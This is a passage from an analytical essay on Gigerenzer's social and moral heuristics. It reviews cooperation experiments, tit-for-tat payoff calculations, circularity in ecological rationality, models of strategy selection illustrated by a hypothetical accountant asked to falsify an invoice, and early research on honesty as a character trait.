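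Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber found in 2012 that when the game sometimes carried out a move the player hadn't chosen, many successful players forgave a single defection. Gigerenzer suggested roughly this change when he described tit-for-two-tats. These results are good evidence that some people use rules of the kind he describes, and that the environment affects which ones they use. But the players were strangers who played for small sums and could easily remember the whole history of the game, so the results don't show that spouses treat each other this way.

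### Does intuition favor cooperation?

Much more research tests the *social heuristics hypothesis*, which sounds like Gigerenzer's theory but makes a different claim. According to Rand and his colleagues, cooperation usually benefits people in daily life because they meet again and have reputations to protect. They get used to cooperating, and do so intuitively even with a stranger they will never meet again. If they stop to think, they realize that selfishness would benefit them more this time.

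Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak tested this in 2012 with groups of four strangers. Each player had 40 cents and could contribute any part of it to a common pool, which the researchers doubled and divided equally. If everyone contributed everything, each player got 80 cents. But a player got back only half of each cent she contributed, so she always earned more by keeping it. Players who decided quickly contributed more than those who took their time. In further experiments, the researchers told some players to decide within 10 seconds and others to wait at least that long, and those in a hurry contributed more.

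Ian Krajbich and colleagues objected in 2015 to inferring intuition from natural differences in speed. People decide quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when they are torn. In a simplified version of this idea, the time a decision takes is

t = k/|d|

where d is how much better one option seems than the other, and k depends on how cautious the person is. Suppose that k is 8 seconds, that the generous players see a difference of 4 in favor of contributing, and that the selfish ones see a difference of 1 in favor of keeping the money. The generous players will take 2 seconds and the selfish ones 8. If the researcher now makes contributing less worthwhile, so that those who still contribute see a difference of only 1 and those who keep the money see one of 4, the selfish players will be the fast ones. Everyone uses the same process in both games. Krajbich and his colleagues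 showed that this happens with real people: by changing the payoffs they could produce the link between speed and generosity, remove it or turn it around.

Time limits should avoid this problem, because the researcher decides who has to hurry. Twenty-one laboratories repeated one of the 2012 experiments in 2017, following a plan they had registered in advance. Across all participants, those under time pressure contributed 0.37 percentage points less than those who had to wait. In the original data, the same calculation showed them contributing 8.6 points more. But about two-thirds of the people under time pressure in the 2017 study had failed to answer within 10 seconds. When the researchers left out everyone who had not kept to the time limits, as the original study had done, the hurried players contributed about 10 points more.

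Leaving out slow players can create such a gap by itself, because it brings back the natural differences in speed that the time limit was meant to remove. In a hypothetical study, each condition has 100 naturally quick people, who contribute 70 percent of their money, and 200 slow people, who contribute 55 percent. Hurrying changes nobody's contribution, so the average in each condition is 60 percent. But if only the quick players meet the deadline and the rest are excluded, the average in the hurried condition rises to 70 percent, 10 points higher than among people who had to wait.

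Reviews of the wider literature have reached different conclusions. Rand's 2016 meta-analysis of 67 studies reported 17 percent more cooperation when experimenters encouraged intuition over deliberation, as long as selfishness was clearly the more profitable choice. In 2020 Amanda Kvarven and colleagues combined 82 experiments with 29,315 participants and found a weaker effect, which was no longer detectable when they excluded six experiments that told people to rely on emotion. Participants may have taken those instructions as a sign that the researchers wanted them to be kind. Ozan Isler, John Maule and Chris Starmer did find more cooperation under time pressure in 2018, using a procedure that got most people to answer in time, so the hypothesis still has some support, although the best-known evidence for it has not held up well.

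None of this counts for or against Gigerenzer's four rules. His heuristics can be conscious or slow, and he thinks the same rule may make people kind or cruel, so he has no reason to expect quick decisions to be generous. The players in these games also chose without seeing what anyone else had done, so they couldn't imitate their peers and could use only the opening move of tit-for-tat.

A different experiment with the same sort of game comes closer to testing them. In 2001 Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr asked 44 people how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the others in their group. About half gave more when the others gave more, but most of these gave somewhat less than the others did. Around 30 percent gave nothing, whatever the others contributed. So many people do seem to respond to how the group behaves, but fewer simply copy it.

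## Can a heuristic's fit to its environment be shown without circular reasoning?

Some people do seem to follow their group or use tit-for-tat. Gigerenzer also wants to explain why they use these rules and not others, and he argues that the rules suit the environments people live in. This argument can easily become circular. For example, someone might say that teenagers copy their friends because copying works well in a teenager's world, and then cite the fact that teenagers keep doing it as evidence that it works well there.

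The word "adapted" helps to hide the circular reasoning because it is ambiguous. Boudry, Vlerick and McKay (2014), in *Can evolution get us off the hook*, quote a 1999 definition that says a heuristic is ecologically rational to the degree that it is "adapted to the structure ...". This could mean that the heuristic gives good results in that environment, which a researcher can often calculate. It could also mean that people have the heuristic *because* it gave good results there, which is a historical claim and needs separate evidence.

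Bullock and Todd, members of Gigerenzer's own research program, acknowledge the problem in *Made to Measure*. They describe using people's present behavior to infer past environments, and then using those environments to predict the mental processes behind present behavior. They call this "clearly circular" but not vicious, because each round produces new predictions to test. They compare it to rational analysis, in which researchers keep revising their description of a problem until the best solution matches what people do.

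That comparison weakens their defense. Someone who keeps revising her account until it matches the behavior is fitting it to the data, and with enough freedom she will always get a match. *The roots of rationality* makes the same point, that without clear constraints, explanations of this kind could present everything as optimal in some form. The new predictions avoid circular reasoning only if she tests them on behavior she has not already used and accepts the result.

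Suppose an animal can look for food in two places, and finds it on 70 percent of visits to one and 30 percent of visits to the other. It would do best to go only to the first. If it splits its visits 70 to 30, it finds food only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent of the time, yet animals and people often split their choices this way. Bullock and Todd note that psychologists who study decisions have taken this as evidence of irrationality, while behavioral ecologists look for conditions in which it is beneficial. Splitting might help when there are competitors, since a place with less food can still have more per animal if the others have all gone elsewhere. A researcher can test this by checking whether animals that feed alone split their visits less. If they split them as much or more, and she replies that their ancestors must have had competitors, she is inferring the environment from the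 behavior she wanted to explain.

### Fixing the rule, the environment and the measure

To avoid circular reasoning, a researcher must specify the rule, describe the environment and choose a measure of success without relying at any step on the fact that people use the rule. Bullock and Todd use an example to show how much the description of the environment matters. Students ask two professors which of two job offers to accept. One professor gives the right advice for 80 percent of all possible pairs of universities, and the other for 70 percent. The students may still be right to prefer the second professor if the pairs that the first gets wrong come up often or matter a lot.

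Suppose that, out of 100 pairs, the first professor gets 20 wrong, while her colleague gets those 20 right but makes 30 mistakes among the other 80. If the 20 pairs make up 40 percent of the questions students actually ask, and the other 80 are equally common among themselves, the first professor is right 60 percent of the time and the colleague 77.5 percent. A researcher who assumed that all 100 pairs were equally common would put them at 80 and 70 percent, and would call the students irrational for preferring the colleague. A researcher who inferred from that preference that the 20 pairs must be common would be arguing in a circle. Counting the questions students ask would avoid both mistakes.

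Take-the-best passes this test. If v is a cue's validity, the odds in favor of the option it picks are

o = v / (1 − v)

If the cues err independently of one another, take-the-best makes the best possible use of them whenever each cue's odds are greater than the product of the odds of all the lower cues. The volunteer's three cues, with odds of 9, 3 and 1.5, meet this condition because 9 is more than 4.5 and 3 is more than 1.5. With validities of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70, the odds are 4, 3 and about 2.3, and the condition fails because 4 is less than the product of the lower two, about 7. When the two lower cues both oppose the first, the odds are therefore about 7 to 4 against the person take-the-best picks.

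For a question such as which of two cities is larger, a researcher can get all these numbers from an almanac without knowing how people answer it. In 2007, Robin Hogarth and Natalia Karelaia did a more general statistical analysis of how the accuracy of several heuristics varies with features of the environment. Şimşek's 2013 study of 51 data sets also described real environments without assuming that people use the heuristic.

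These results show where take-the-best would succeed, but experiments by Bröder and his colleagues come closer to showing that people use it because it succeeds. They varied the heuristic's payoff, and they set the payoffs before anyone made a choice.

### When tit-for-tat pays

A researcher can make the same sort of calculation to find out whether a newcomer could earn more with another strategy when everyone else follows tit-for-tat. As before, two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. After every round there is a probability w of another, so games last 1/(1 − w) rounds on average.

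Two tit-for-tat players get 3 points in every round, so each expects a total of

3/(1 − w)

A newcomer who always defects gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round:

5 + w/(1 − w)

He does no better than the others if 3 ≥ 5(1 − w) + w, which means that w must be at least 1/2. He could also defect and cooperate by turns. Tit-for-tat would copy him one round late, so he would get 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on:

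5/(1 − w²)

Alternating is no better than cooperating if 3(1 + w) ≥ 5, which means w is at least 2/3. Between the two thresholds, alternating does better than cooperating, although constant defection doesn't. If w is 0.6, for example, tit-for-tat players expect 7.5 points, a constant defector 6.5 and an alternator about 7.8.

Because tit-for-tat considers only the last move, the newcomer faces just two situations, one where his partner is about to cooperate and one where his partner is about to defect. If he acts the same way each time he is in a given situation, he will end up always cooperating, always defecting or alternating. No more complicated strategy can beat the best of these three, so the rest don't need to be checked. So if w is at least 2/3, which means games last three rounds or more on average, no newcomer can do better than tit-for-tat. The political scientist Robert Axelrod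 proved a general version of this result in 1981.

This argument doesn't depend on whether people actually use tit-for-tat, and its result could have been unfavorable to the rule, as it is when w is small. But people may not cooperate even when, by this calculation, they would benefit. Dal Bó and Fréchette found in 2011 that cooperation became common only under stricter conditions than theory requires.

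### Origins and errors

The calculation doesn't show how tit-for-tat gets started. Among constant defectors, a lone tit-for-tat player loses a point in the first round and never makes it up. With w at 0.9, tit-for-tat players start to do better than the defectors around them once about 5 percent of their games are with one another. Tit-for-tat also can't keep out unconditional cooperators, since they earn the same 3 points a round. If enough of them join the population, a defector can exploit them.

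It also assumes that nobody makes mistakes. Gigerenzer points out that one nasty act can start an endless feud. Suppose each player occasionally does the opposite of what he intended. One mistake leads the two players to take turns exploiting each other, and another can either restore cooperation or leave both defecting. In a long enough game, even if mistakes are rare, both players cooperate in a quarter of the rounds, both defect in another quarter, and they take turns exploiting each other in the rest. Each averages (3 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points a round, the same as if both had tossed coins.

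Gigerenzer's remedy was tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. A player who alternates between cooperating and defecting never triggers retaliation, and so averages 4 points a round against it. *Direct reciprocity* describes generous tit-for-tat, which occasionally forgives a defection. If it forgives a share q of defections, then in a long game without mistakes a constant defector averages 1 + 4q points a round against it, and an alternator averages (5 + 3q)/2. Neither averages more than 3 if q is at most 1/3. Which version works best therefore depends on how often people make mistakes and how many would exploit forgiveness. A researcher would have to measure both before claiming that a particular version fits.

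For a social rule, the environment also includes the rules other people follow. *Direct reciprocity* reports that tit-for-tat won Axelrod's second computer tournament against a field of 62 entries, many designed to counter it. A different field could have produced a different winner. To show that tit-for-tat suits a village or an office, a researcher would need to know how people there treat someone who is kind or nasty to them.

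### What counts as success

Players in these games try to score points, but people disagree about what to count in moral life. Suppose Anna and three neighbors each have $10 and can pay it into a fund to repair their road. Every dollar in the fund is worth $2 to the neighborhood, and all four benefit equally. Anna says she wants to do her share, which she takes to mean paying in the full $10. The table compares three rules she might follow when her neighbors pay nothing and when they pay everything.

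| Anna's rule | What she ends up with if they pay nothing | What she ends up with if they pay everything | When she acts like her neighbors | When she does what she said she wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep the money | $10 | $25 | If they pay nothing | Never |
| Imitate the neighbors | $10 | $20 | Always | If they pay everything |
| Always pay | $5 | $20 | If they pay everything | Always |

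Keeping the money is best for Anna financially, imitation makes the group most alike, and always paying best serves her stated goal. A researcher who chooses the measure after seeing what Anna does can say that any of the three rules fits the environment.

Gigerenzer uses different measures of success for different purposes. When he explains why people keep defaults, he says that doing so creates homogeneity and so helps hold a society together. When he recommends changing a default, he wants to help people reach their own goals. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019), in *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, also understand ecological rationality as success by people's own standards. Denmark's organ donation default succeeds by the first measure and fails by the second. It had made Danes nearly all alike, since only about 4 percent were potential donors, but 69 percent had said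 they were willing to donate.

Choosing the morally correct measure would be as hard here as it was for Sunstein when he tried to show that people make moral errors. But explaining why a rule persists requires knowing only what makes people keep or drop it. The relevant measure is money if Anna's neighbors copy whoever is richest, and conformity if they shun anyone who stands out. Researchers can find this out by observing whom people copy and whom they avoid.

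### Darwin's tribes

Gigerenzer takes the idea of group coherence from Darwin's argument that a tribe of brave, sympathetic people who helped one another would defeat most other tribes. Gigerenzer thinks the default and imitate-your-peers heuristics can make a group cohere, regardless of what the default is or what the majority does.

But Darwin's tribe wins because its members help one another, which is different from behaving alike. If most of the warriors run away and the rest imitate them, everyone behaves alike and the tribe loses. Even if Darwin was right, his argument supports courage and sympathy better than it supports copying the majority.

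It may also be a mistake to look for a purpose at all. In *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm* (1979), the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticized their colleagues for dividing organisms into separate traits and making up an adaptive story for each. Spandrels are the tapering triangular spaces left over when a dome rests on arches. Those in St. Mark's in Venice are there because of the arches, though their mosaics are so fine that a visitor might think the architect wanted the spaces for the pictures. Queller (1995), in *The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox*, treated the article as an exercise in rhetoric, but its warning is reasonable.

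Bullock and Todd describe a possible spandrel, or by-product, in the mind. When experimenters trained animals to prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E, the animals also preferred B to D, which nobody had taught them. Simple learning by association can produce this apparent capacity for consistent preferences, so it may be a side effect of learning to tell similar things apart. Keeping defaults could likewise make a society more uniform without existing for that purpose, if people leave a form alone because it is tedious or because they trust whoever wrote it.

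Even a correct account of a rule's benefits wouldn't show which mental process produces the behavior. Boudry and colleagues discuss someone who runs from a rustle in the leaves. If running away does 1 unit of harm and being caught by a predator does 100, running is the better choice whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 percent. Evolution could have produced this behavior by making people overestimate the danger. But someone who correctly puts the chance at 2 percent would also run, as a precaution. Similarly, a group could cohere because its members imitate one another, fear punishment, or have talked things over and agreed.

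Boudry and colleagues also object to giving a person credit for what evolution has done. They call this a "locus shift", because it moves success from one level to another. A bias that helped our ancestors survive doesn't make someone who has it today rational. Moral cases add a further level, the group, since a rule that helped a tribe may not have helped the individuals who followed it. Anna, for example, would have earned $5 more by paying nothing in a group where everyone else paid for the road.

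### Comparing rival rules

Gigerenzer has a good reply to the charge of storytelling. He always judges a heuristic's success against that of other strategies. A story about a single rule is easy to make up, but a comparison with named alternatives can show that the rule does worse, as tit-for-tat does when another round is unlikely.

This reply works for claims about what succeeds now, but not for claims about origins. Bullock and Todd concede that we generally know little about past environments, and that a mechanism's present surroundings need not resemble those that shaped it. Rich and colleagues also cast doubt on the argument that a long period of selection would have given people good rules, because they calculate that the search for even an adequate toolbox would take astronomical resources. Gigerenzer's policy advice depends only on the claims about the present, but he also needs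 the history if he wants to say that people keep defaults *because* doing so held groups together.

Researchers can still test rival ideas about what a rule is for. Gigerenzer says that imitation brings acceptance by the group and lets people learn what earlier generations already knew. Someone who copies others to learn should copy just as much in private. In the 1950s Solomon Asch asked people to judge the lengths of lines after hearing several others give the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the majority much less often when they could write their answers privately, which means many had been trying not to stand out. This counts against learning as the main reason for copying in Asch's task. It doesn't show that copying helped the group, because avoiding ridicule benefits the person who copies.

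The equality heuristic would be easier to test against a rival in a moral setting. A researcher could randomly assign teams to divide their earnings equally or by hours worked, and count the disputes over the following months. Gigerenzer might predict that equal division causes fewer disputes than division by hours when nobody can tell who did how much, and more when everyone can. If the teams could later change their rule, the researcher could also see whether they dropped the one that had caused more disputes.

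Measuring whether a rule helps a group survive is harder, but possible. In 2003 Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler used historical records of 83 American communes from the 19th century to test whether those that demanded more sacrifices from their members lasted longer. They found this relationship among the religious communes but not the secular ones. A similar study of imitation would need a record of how closely members copied one another, made before anyone knew which communes would survive.

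## What decides which heuristic a person uses?

Even if a researcher shows that tit-for-tat suits one environment and imitation suits another, she can't predict what a person will do until she knows which rule that person will use. Psychologists call this the strategy selection problem. It matters most when the two rules lead to different actions.

Suppose Maya, a junior accountant, has a manager who asks her to put a false date on an invoice. A colleague has just refused the same request. Under the rule "if a person is an authority, follow requests", Maya would comply, and under imitate-your-peers she would refuse. The manager may be in the room or on the telephone, and the colleague may be a friend or someone she barely knows, which makes four situations. Each rule alone fits only one pattern of behavior, which is complying in all four situations for the first rule and refusing in all four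 for the second. But if a researcher can decide after each choice which rule Maya must have been using, the two rules together fit all 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible patterns, so adding a third rule couldn't make the toolbox any more flexible.

A rule for selecting the heuristic solves the problem. "Maya follows her manager if he is in the room, and her colleague otherwise" fits one pattern out of 16, so it is as easy to refute as either heuristic alone. Gigerenzer has no such rule for Burger's experiment, in which most people kept giving shocks after seeing someone refuse. In Milgram's version with two refusing peers, only 10 percent continued to the end. Imitate-your-peers predicts refusal whether one peer refuses or two. Unless some other difference between the experiments was the cause, something outside the heuristic has to explain why more people followed it in Milgram's version.

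### Charging for extra rules

In 2013 Benjamin Scheibehenne, Jörg Rieskamp and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers showed how to penalize a toolbox for having too many tools, a problem they called "strategy sprawl". They used Bayesian statistics, in which a model's probability is divided among all the results it allows, so the more results it allows, the less probability each can have. The table applies this to Maya, assuming that someone who follows a definite rule does the opposite by mistake one time in ten.

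| Model | Probability that she complies in all four situations | Probability that she complies only when the manager is in the room |
|---|---|---|
| Always obeys authority | 0.656 | 0.008 |
| Uses either rule, with equal chances each time | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Obeys if the manager is in the room, otherwise imitates | 0.008 | 0.656 |

If Maya complies all four times, the unrestricted toolbox fits her behavior, but the simple authority rule made that behavior about ten times more probable. If she complies only when the manager is in the room, the toolbox makes her behavior about eight times more probable than the authority rule does, but the selection rule makes it ten times more probable than the toolbox does. Researchers can therefore add a second heuristic when the evidence is strong enough to justify it. Scheibehenne and his colleagues applied the method to data on judgment, children's cognitive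 development and category learning. The method helps only if the researcher states the selection rule before seeing the choices.

### Rules that the situation allows

Gigerenzer thinks the environment limits which heuristics a person can use. For example, nobody can keep a default when there isn't one, or imitate peers whose behavior they can't see. If more than one heuristic is still possible, he thinks other features of the situation make one of them more likely.

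Julian Marewski and Lael Schooler developed the first idea in *Cognitive niches* (2011). A strategy's cognitive niche is the set of situations in which a person can apply it, given what she knows and can remember. The recognition heuristic, for example, works only for someone who has heard of just one of two cities. If she has heard of both, she may still notice that one name comes to mind faster. Take-the-best requires her to remember facts about the cities. *The Cognitive Niches of Knowledge-Based Decision Strategies* uses patterns in how objects and facts occur on the internet to predict how likely people are to recall a fact, and how quickly. The prediction about which strategies are available doesn't depend on what anyone chose, so a researcher doesn't have the freedom that Maya's case allows.

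If the niches of different heuristics never overlapped, people would never have to choose between heuristics. Marewski (2010) examined the hypothesis that niches don't overlap in his dissertation. The hypothesis yields one useful prediction about Maya, that she can't imitate her colleague's refusal if she doesn't know about it. But once she has seen both the manager's request and the refusal, she can follow either rule.

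For the second step, Gigerenzer uses Fiske's four types of relationship, which include equality matching and market pricing. People switch among all four throughout the day.

| Relationship | How people treat each other | Rule Gigerenzer expects |
|---|---|---|
| Authority ranking | Subordinates defer, and superiors look after them | Follow the authority's requests |
| Equality matching | They keep track of favors, or give each person one vote | Divide equally |
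| Market pricing | They weigh costs and benefits | Divide by contribution |
| Community sharing | They treat members of the group as equivalent | None named |

Maya has an authority ranking relationship with her manager and perhaps an equality matching one with her colleague. Fiske's types describe her conflict well, but we can't tell from them how she resolves it. Also, none of the types specifically triggers the default heuristic or tit-for-tat.

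There is good evidence that people's moral expectations depend on the relationship. In 2021 Brian Earp and colleagues asked one group of Americans how far relationships such as siblings or housemates should involve care, hierarchy, reciprocity or mating. Their answers accurately predicted how wrong a second group would judge various acts to be within each relationship, which shows that classifying relationships can do more than redescribe behavior. But the study measured judgments of wrongness, which could come from weighing several expectations at once, so it doesn't show that a relationship triggers one particular rule.

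### Learning from payoffs

Rieskamp and Otto (2006), in *SSL*, proposed that people learn which strategy to use from how well each has worked. (The initials stand for "strategy selection learning".) Each strategy has an expectancy q, and the chance that a person uses strategy i is its share of the total:

P(i) = qᵢ / (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ)

If obeying authority has an expectancy of 20 for Maya and imitating her peers has 10, the chance that she obeys is 20/30, or two-thirds. After each choice, she adds the payoff to the expectancy of the strategy she used and leaves the other unchanged. If she imitates her peers and gains 10, both expectancies become 20 and the chance of obeying falls to one-half. If she obeys and gains 10, it rises to 30/40, or three-quarters. If she obeys and loses 15, it falls to 5/15, or one-third.

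Under this model, all 16 of Maya's patterns are possible, but some are more likely than others. If her expectancies are 20 and 10 and she doesn't learn along the way, she would comply in all four situations about 20 percent of the time and refuse in all four about 1 percent of the time.

The learning model was an alternative to a 1978 proposal by Lee Roy Beach and Terence Mitchell that people compare the costs and benefits of each strategy and choose the best. Rieskamp (2008), in *The importance of learning when making inferences*, points out that this could lead to an infinite regress, because a person needs a strategy to compare the costs and benefits, and then needs a way to select that strategy. In the learning model, successes and failures change a person's tendency to use each strategy, without the person having to decide how to choose one.

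Rieskamp tested the idea on the first of the two experiments in which Newell, Weston and Shanks had counted how many people followed each step of take-the-best. The 24 participants made 180 choices between shares. For each choice, they could buy up to six facts at 1p each, and they earned 7p for a correct answer. Buying all six facts left a gain of at most 1p, while guessing without buying any earned 3.5p on average. If people had compared costs and benefits at the start, they should have bought very little from the first choice onward. But Rieskamp's model fitted the data best when it assumed that most participants initially preferred to weigh all the facts. The estimated initial chance of using take-the-best was 41 percent on average. Participants moved toward take-the-best, the cheaper strategy, as they gained experience.

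This is good evidence against a careful calculation at the outset, but weaker evidence that people were learning to *select strategies*. The researchers hadn't told participants how valid each fact was, and revealed the order of validity only after 60 and 120 choices. People can't follow take-the-best until they know which fact is most valid, so some of what looks like a change of strategy may have been people learning which fact to buy first. The model assigned an average probability of 71 percent to the choices people made, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Rieskamp also concedes that researchers never observe a strategy directly, and that a model without strategies might explain the same choices better.

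### Estimating what a strategy is worth

The learning model also treats all problems in an environment alike. Maya's chance of obeying would be the same whether her manager was in the room or on the telephone. Lieder and Griffiths, in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning* (2017), propose that people instead learn to predict how well each strategy will work on the particular problem in front of them. A person chooses the strategy with the highest

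value = expected benefit − (cost of a second × expected time in seconds)

Suppose that weighing everything brings an expected benefit of 10 and takes 30 seconds, while copying someone brings 8 and takes 5 seconds. If each second spent deciding subtracts 0.05 from the benefit, weighing everything yields a net benefit of 8.5 and copying yields 7.75, so the person should weigh everything. If she is in a hurry and each second subtracts 0.2, weighing everything yields 4 and copying yields 7, so she should copy.

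To avoid the regress, Lieder and Griffiths assume that people make these estimates with almost no effort. A person notices a few features of the problem and combines them, using weights learned from experience. A simple neural network could do this in a fraction of a second, and the person doesn't have to choose a method for making the estimates.

They tested the idea by teaching 100 people two ways to sort a list of numbers. Cocktail sort is quick for lists that are short or almost in order, and merge sort is quicker for long lists that are nearly in reverse order. After 11 practice lists, participants chose a method for each of 18 new lists, knowing that they would have to carry out one of their choices. They picked merge sort for 82 percent of the long reversed lists, but for only 30 percent of the long lists that were nearly in order and 27 percent of the short ones. Of the participants,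 83 percent chose merge sort more often when it was the faster method than when it wasn't. This pattern appeared in 70.5 percent of simulations based on the theory, so people did better than expected.

Rieskamp and Otto's model failed here because cocktail sort had been faster on most of the practice lists, so the model's learned expectancies favored it for every list. Its defenders could reply that people learn a separate set of expectancies for each kind of problem. Lieder and Griffiths accept that this would work if the lists came already grouped by kind, but in real life people usually have to work out what kind of problem they have.

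Lieder and Griffiths's theory can also explain why people change strategy without feedback on their choices. In 1988 John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson had people choose between gambles, hiding the payoffs until participants clicked on them. People concentrated more on the most probable outcome when they had only 15 seconds, or when one outcome was much more probable than the rest. They did this although the problems came in random order and nobody told them how their choices had turned out. Lieder and Griffiths reproduced both changes in simulations, but they first trained the model on 1,440 problems with feedback, to represent what people already knew about gambles. The theory therefore still depends on earlier feedback, which people may have received long before the experiment.

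*Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* goes further by calculating which strategies make the best trade-off, instead of starting from a list. The calculation produced both take-the-best and weighing-and-adding. This is a useful answer to the complaint that psychologists invent heuristics to suit their data, because these strategies came from the task and the effort thinking requires.

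The idea is harder to apply to Maya. Obeying her manager and copying her colleague take about equally long, so time gives her little reason to choose one over the other. Her choice then depends on the expected benefit, which could mean keeping her job, keeping a friend or keeping the accounts honest. Lieder and Griffiths can explain how someone who wants one of these things should pursue it, but they would need a separate theory to explain which one Maya wants.

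### One process in place of many tools

If people use only one process, they don't have to select a strategy. Michael Lee and Tarrant Cummins showed in 2004 that take-the-best and weighing all the cues could be two settings of the threshold model that Newell, Collins and Lee later tested. In 2005 Ben Newell suggested replacing the toolbox metaphor with that of an "adjustable spanner".

The change of metaphor helps only if the researcher keeps the settings fixed. A researcher who can pick a new threshold for every choice can explain as much as one who can pick a new heuristic for every choice. Suppose Maya weighs her manager's request against her colleague's refusal in the same way each time. Her manager's presence may make her more likely to comply, and friendship with her colleague may make her less likely to, but neither ever has the opposite effect. She could then comply always, never,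 only when the manager is in the room, only when the colleague isn't a friend, only when both are true, or whenever at least one is true. These are six of the 16 possible patterns. If she complied only when the manager was on the telephone rather than in the room, this account would be wrong.

However, "obey if the manager is in the room, otherwise imitate" produces one of the same six patterns, so we can't always tell from Maya's choices alone whether she has one process or two. Marewski, Bröder and Glöckner (2018) write in *Some Metatheoretical Reflections on Adaptive Decision Making and the Strategy Selection Problem* that the contrast between single-mechanism and multi-mechanism theories has led to many controversies and to new models and methods.

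Andreas Glöckner and Tilmann Betsch proposed a different single process in 2008, in which people take in all the facts in front of them at once. Each fact supports one option or the other, the options compete, and the network of facts and options settles on the interpretation that fits together best. As one option pulls ahead, the facts in its favor also come to seem more important. Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon had found this pattern in 1999 when they asked people to decide a libel case about a message posted on the internet. After reaching a verdict, people agreed more with the arguments for it, and less with the arguments against it, than they had when they first rated them.

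One could look for this by asking Maya, while she is still deciding, how good she thinks her colleague's objection is. If she is weighing everything in parallel, the objection should seem weaker to her as she moves toward complying. If she is following an authority, she is ignoring the objection and has no reason to revise her opinion of it. She should be asked before she commits herself, because people also justify their choices afterwards.

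The theory works best when all the facts are available at once. Glöckner and Betsch accept that people sometimes have to search for more, and they add a second network that selects how to search. The theory therefore still has the selection problem, but for fewer decisions.

### The difficulty of finding a good toolbox

Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues (2018) raise a different objection in *Demons of Ecological Rationality*. A heuristic may be easy to apply, but they argue that it is extremely hard for any process to find a set of heuristics, and a way of choosing among them, that suits the environment. Even for a single heuristic that searches twenty cues, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible search orders, and checking them all at a million a second would take around 77,000 years. A large number of possibilities doesn't make a problem intractable, because there may be a shortcut. But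 they prove, given an assumption that nearly all computer scientists accept, that finding a suitable set of heuristics and a way of choosing among them is intractable, which means that no method can solve every case of the problem in a reasonable time as the cases get bigger.

The result applies to learning as well as to natural selection, so Gigerenzer can't avoid it by saying that people learn their selection rules instead of inheriting them. Rich and colleagues tried several plausible extra assumptions, and the problem remained. They allow that humans could still have got a good toolbox by extraordinary luck. In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (2020), they extend the argument to theories on which people make the best use of limited mental resources, including Lieder and Griffiths's.

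This is a strong objection to any claim that evolution or experience *guarantees* people good heuristics, but it is less damaging to the claim that people use heuristics. An intractable problem can have many easy cases, and people in Rieskamp's and Bröder's experiments moved toward the better of two strategies within a couple of hundred choices. If people select rules rather badly, Gigerenzer would be wrong that they generally choose heuristics that match the task, but he could still be right that Maya is following one of his four rules, or the rule about authority.

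### Moral choices without feedback

Most tests of these models use shares, gambles and lists of numbers, where a computer can immediately tell people whether they were right. In 2025 Maximilian Maier, Vanessa Cheung and Lieder reported four experiments that applied the learning approach to moral choices, with more than 2,000 participants. The participants faced dilemmas in which following a moral rule led to one choice and weighing good consequences against bad ones led to another. They saw how each decision turned out before making the next. Following the rule usually ended better for some participants, while weighing consequences usually ended better for others. Over 13 dilemmas, people moved toward whichever approach had worked. Many seemed to have learned something about how to decide, beyond which actions to take, and the effect carried over to decisions about donating to charity.

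This is the best evidence so far that people learn to select strategies for moral problems. But the experiment compared moral rules with weighing, and didn't include imitation, equal division, tit-for-tat or keeping a default. Participants also learned the consequences quickly and clearly, which seldom happens in moral life. Someone who registers as an organ donor never learns the outcome, and a parent may wait 20 years to learn whether she was too strict.

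When feedback does arrive, it may not come from the people harmed. Suppose Maya starts with expectancies of 20 for obeying and 10 for imitating, and her manager's gratitude is worth 10 each time she complies. After she has complied five times, the expectancy of obeying is 70 and her chance of complying again is 70/80, or 87.5 percent. If auditors then discover the false dates and she loses 50, her chance of complying falls back to two-thirds. If the invoices harm only a supplier she never meets, she loses nothing, and under Rieskamp and Otto's model her chance of complying will keep rising.

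Researchers could test that prediction with a game. In each round, a leader could ask the participant to take money from a stranger, just after another player has refused. The researchers would vary whether the leader or the other player rewards the participant for siding with them, and whether the participant hears what the stranger lost. If people learn only from their own payoffs, hearing about the stranger's loss shouldn't change how often they obey the leader. If it does, the model needs to include harm to other people as a payoff, and the researchers would have to specify how much weight that harm gets before the game begins.

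## Do stable differences between people undercut an environment-centered account?

Another accountant with the same manager and colleague as Maya might refuse to falsify an invoice every time, and might never have cheated at school. Gigerenzer doesn't deny that such people exist, but he thinks observers give character too much credit, a mistake psychologists call the fundamental attribution error. He writes that the answer to why donor rates differ between countries "is not a difference in character or knowledge". He thinks differences in behavior come more from people using the same rule in different environments than from differences in character. However, if people who behave well in one environment also tend to behave well in others, part of the explanation must be something about the people themselves.

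### Nine tests of honesty

In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal when they thought nobody would find out. For example, some could change their answers while grading their own tests, and some could keep a coin that came with a puzzle. If honesty were a single trait, a child who cheated on one test should usually have cheated on the others. But the average correlation between two tests, published in 1928, was only about 0.23. (A correlation of 1 would mean that both tests ranked the children in the same order, and 0 that one test's results don't help predict the other's.) Squaring 0.23 gives about 0.05, so one test accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in another.

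Critics of the idea of character have cited this figure ever since. Its defenders reply that one test is a poor measure of honesty, just as one question is a poor exam. Traub and Rowley (1991) point out that scientists repeat important measurements because an average is more precise than a single result. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the size of the improvement. If k similar tests have an average correlation of r, the reliability of their combined score is

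R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

which is the correlation we would expect with the combined score on k other tests of the same kind. For nine tests, R = (9 × 0.23) / (1 + 8 × 0.23), or about 0.73.

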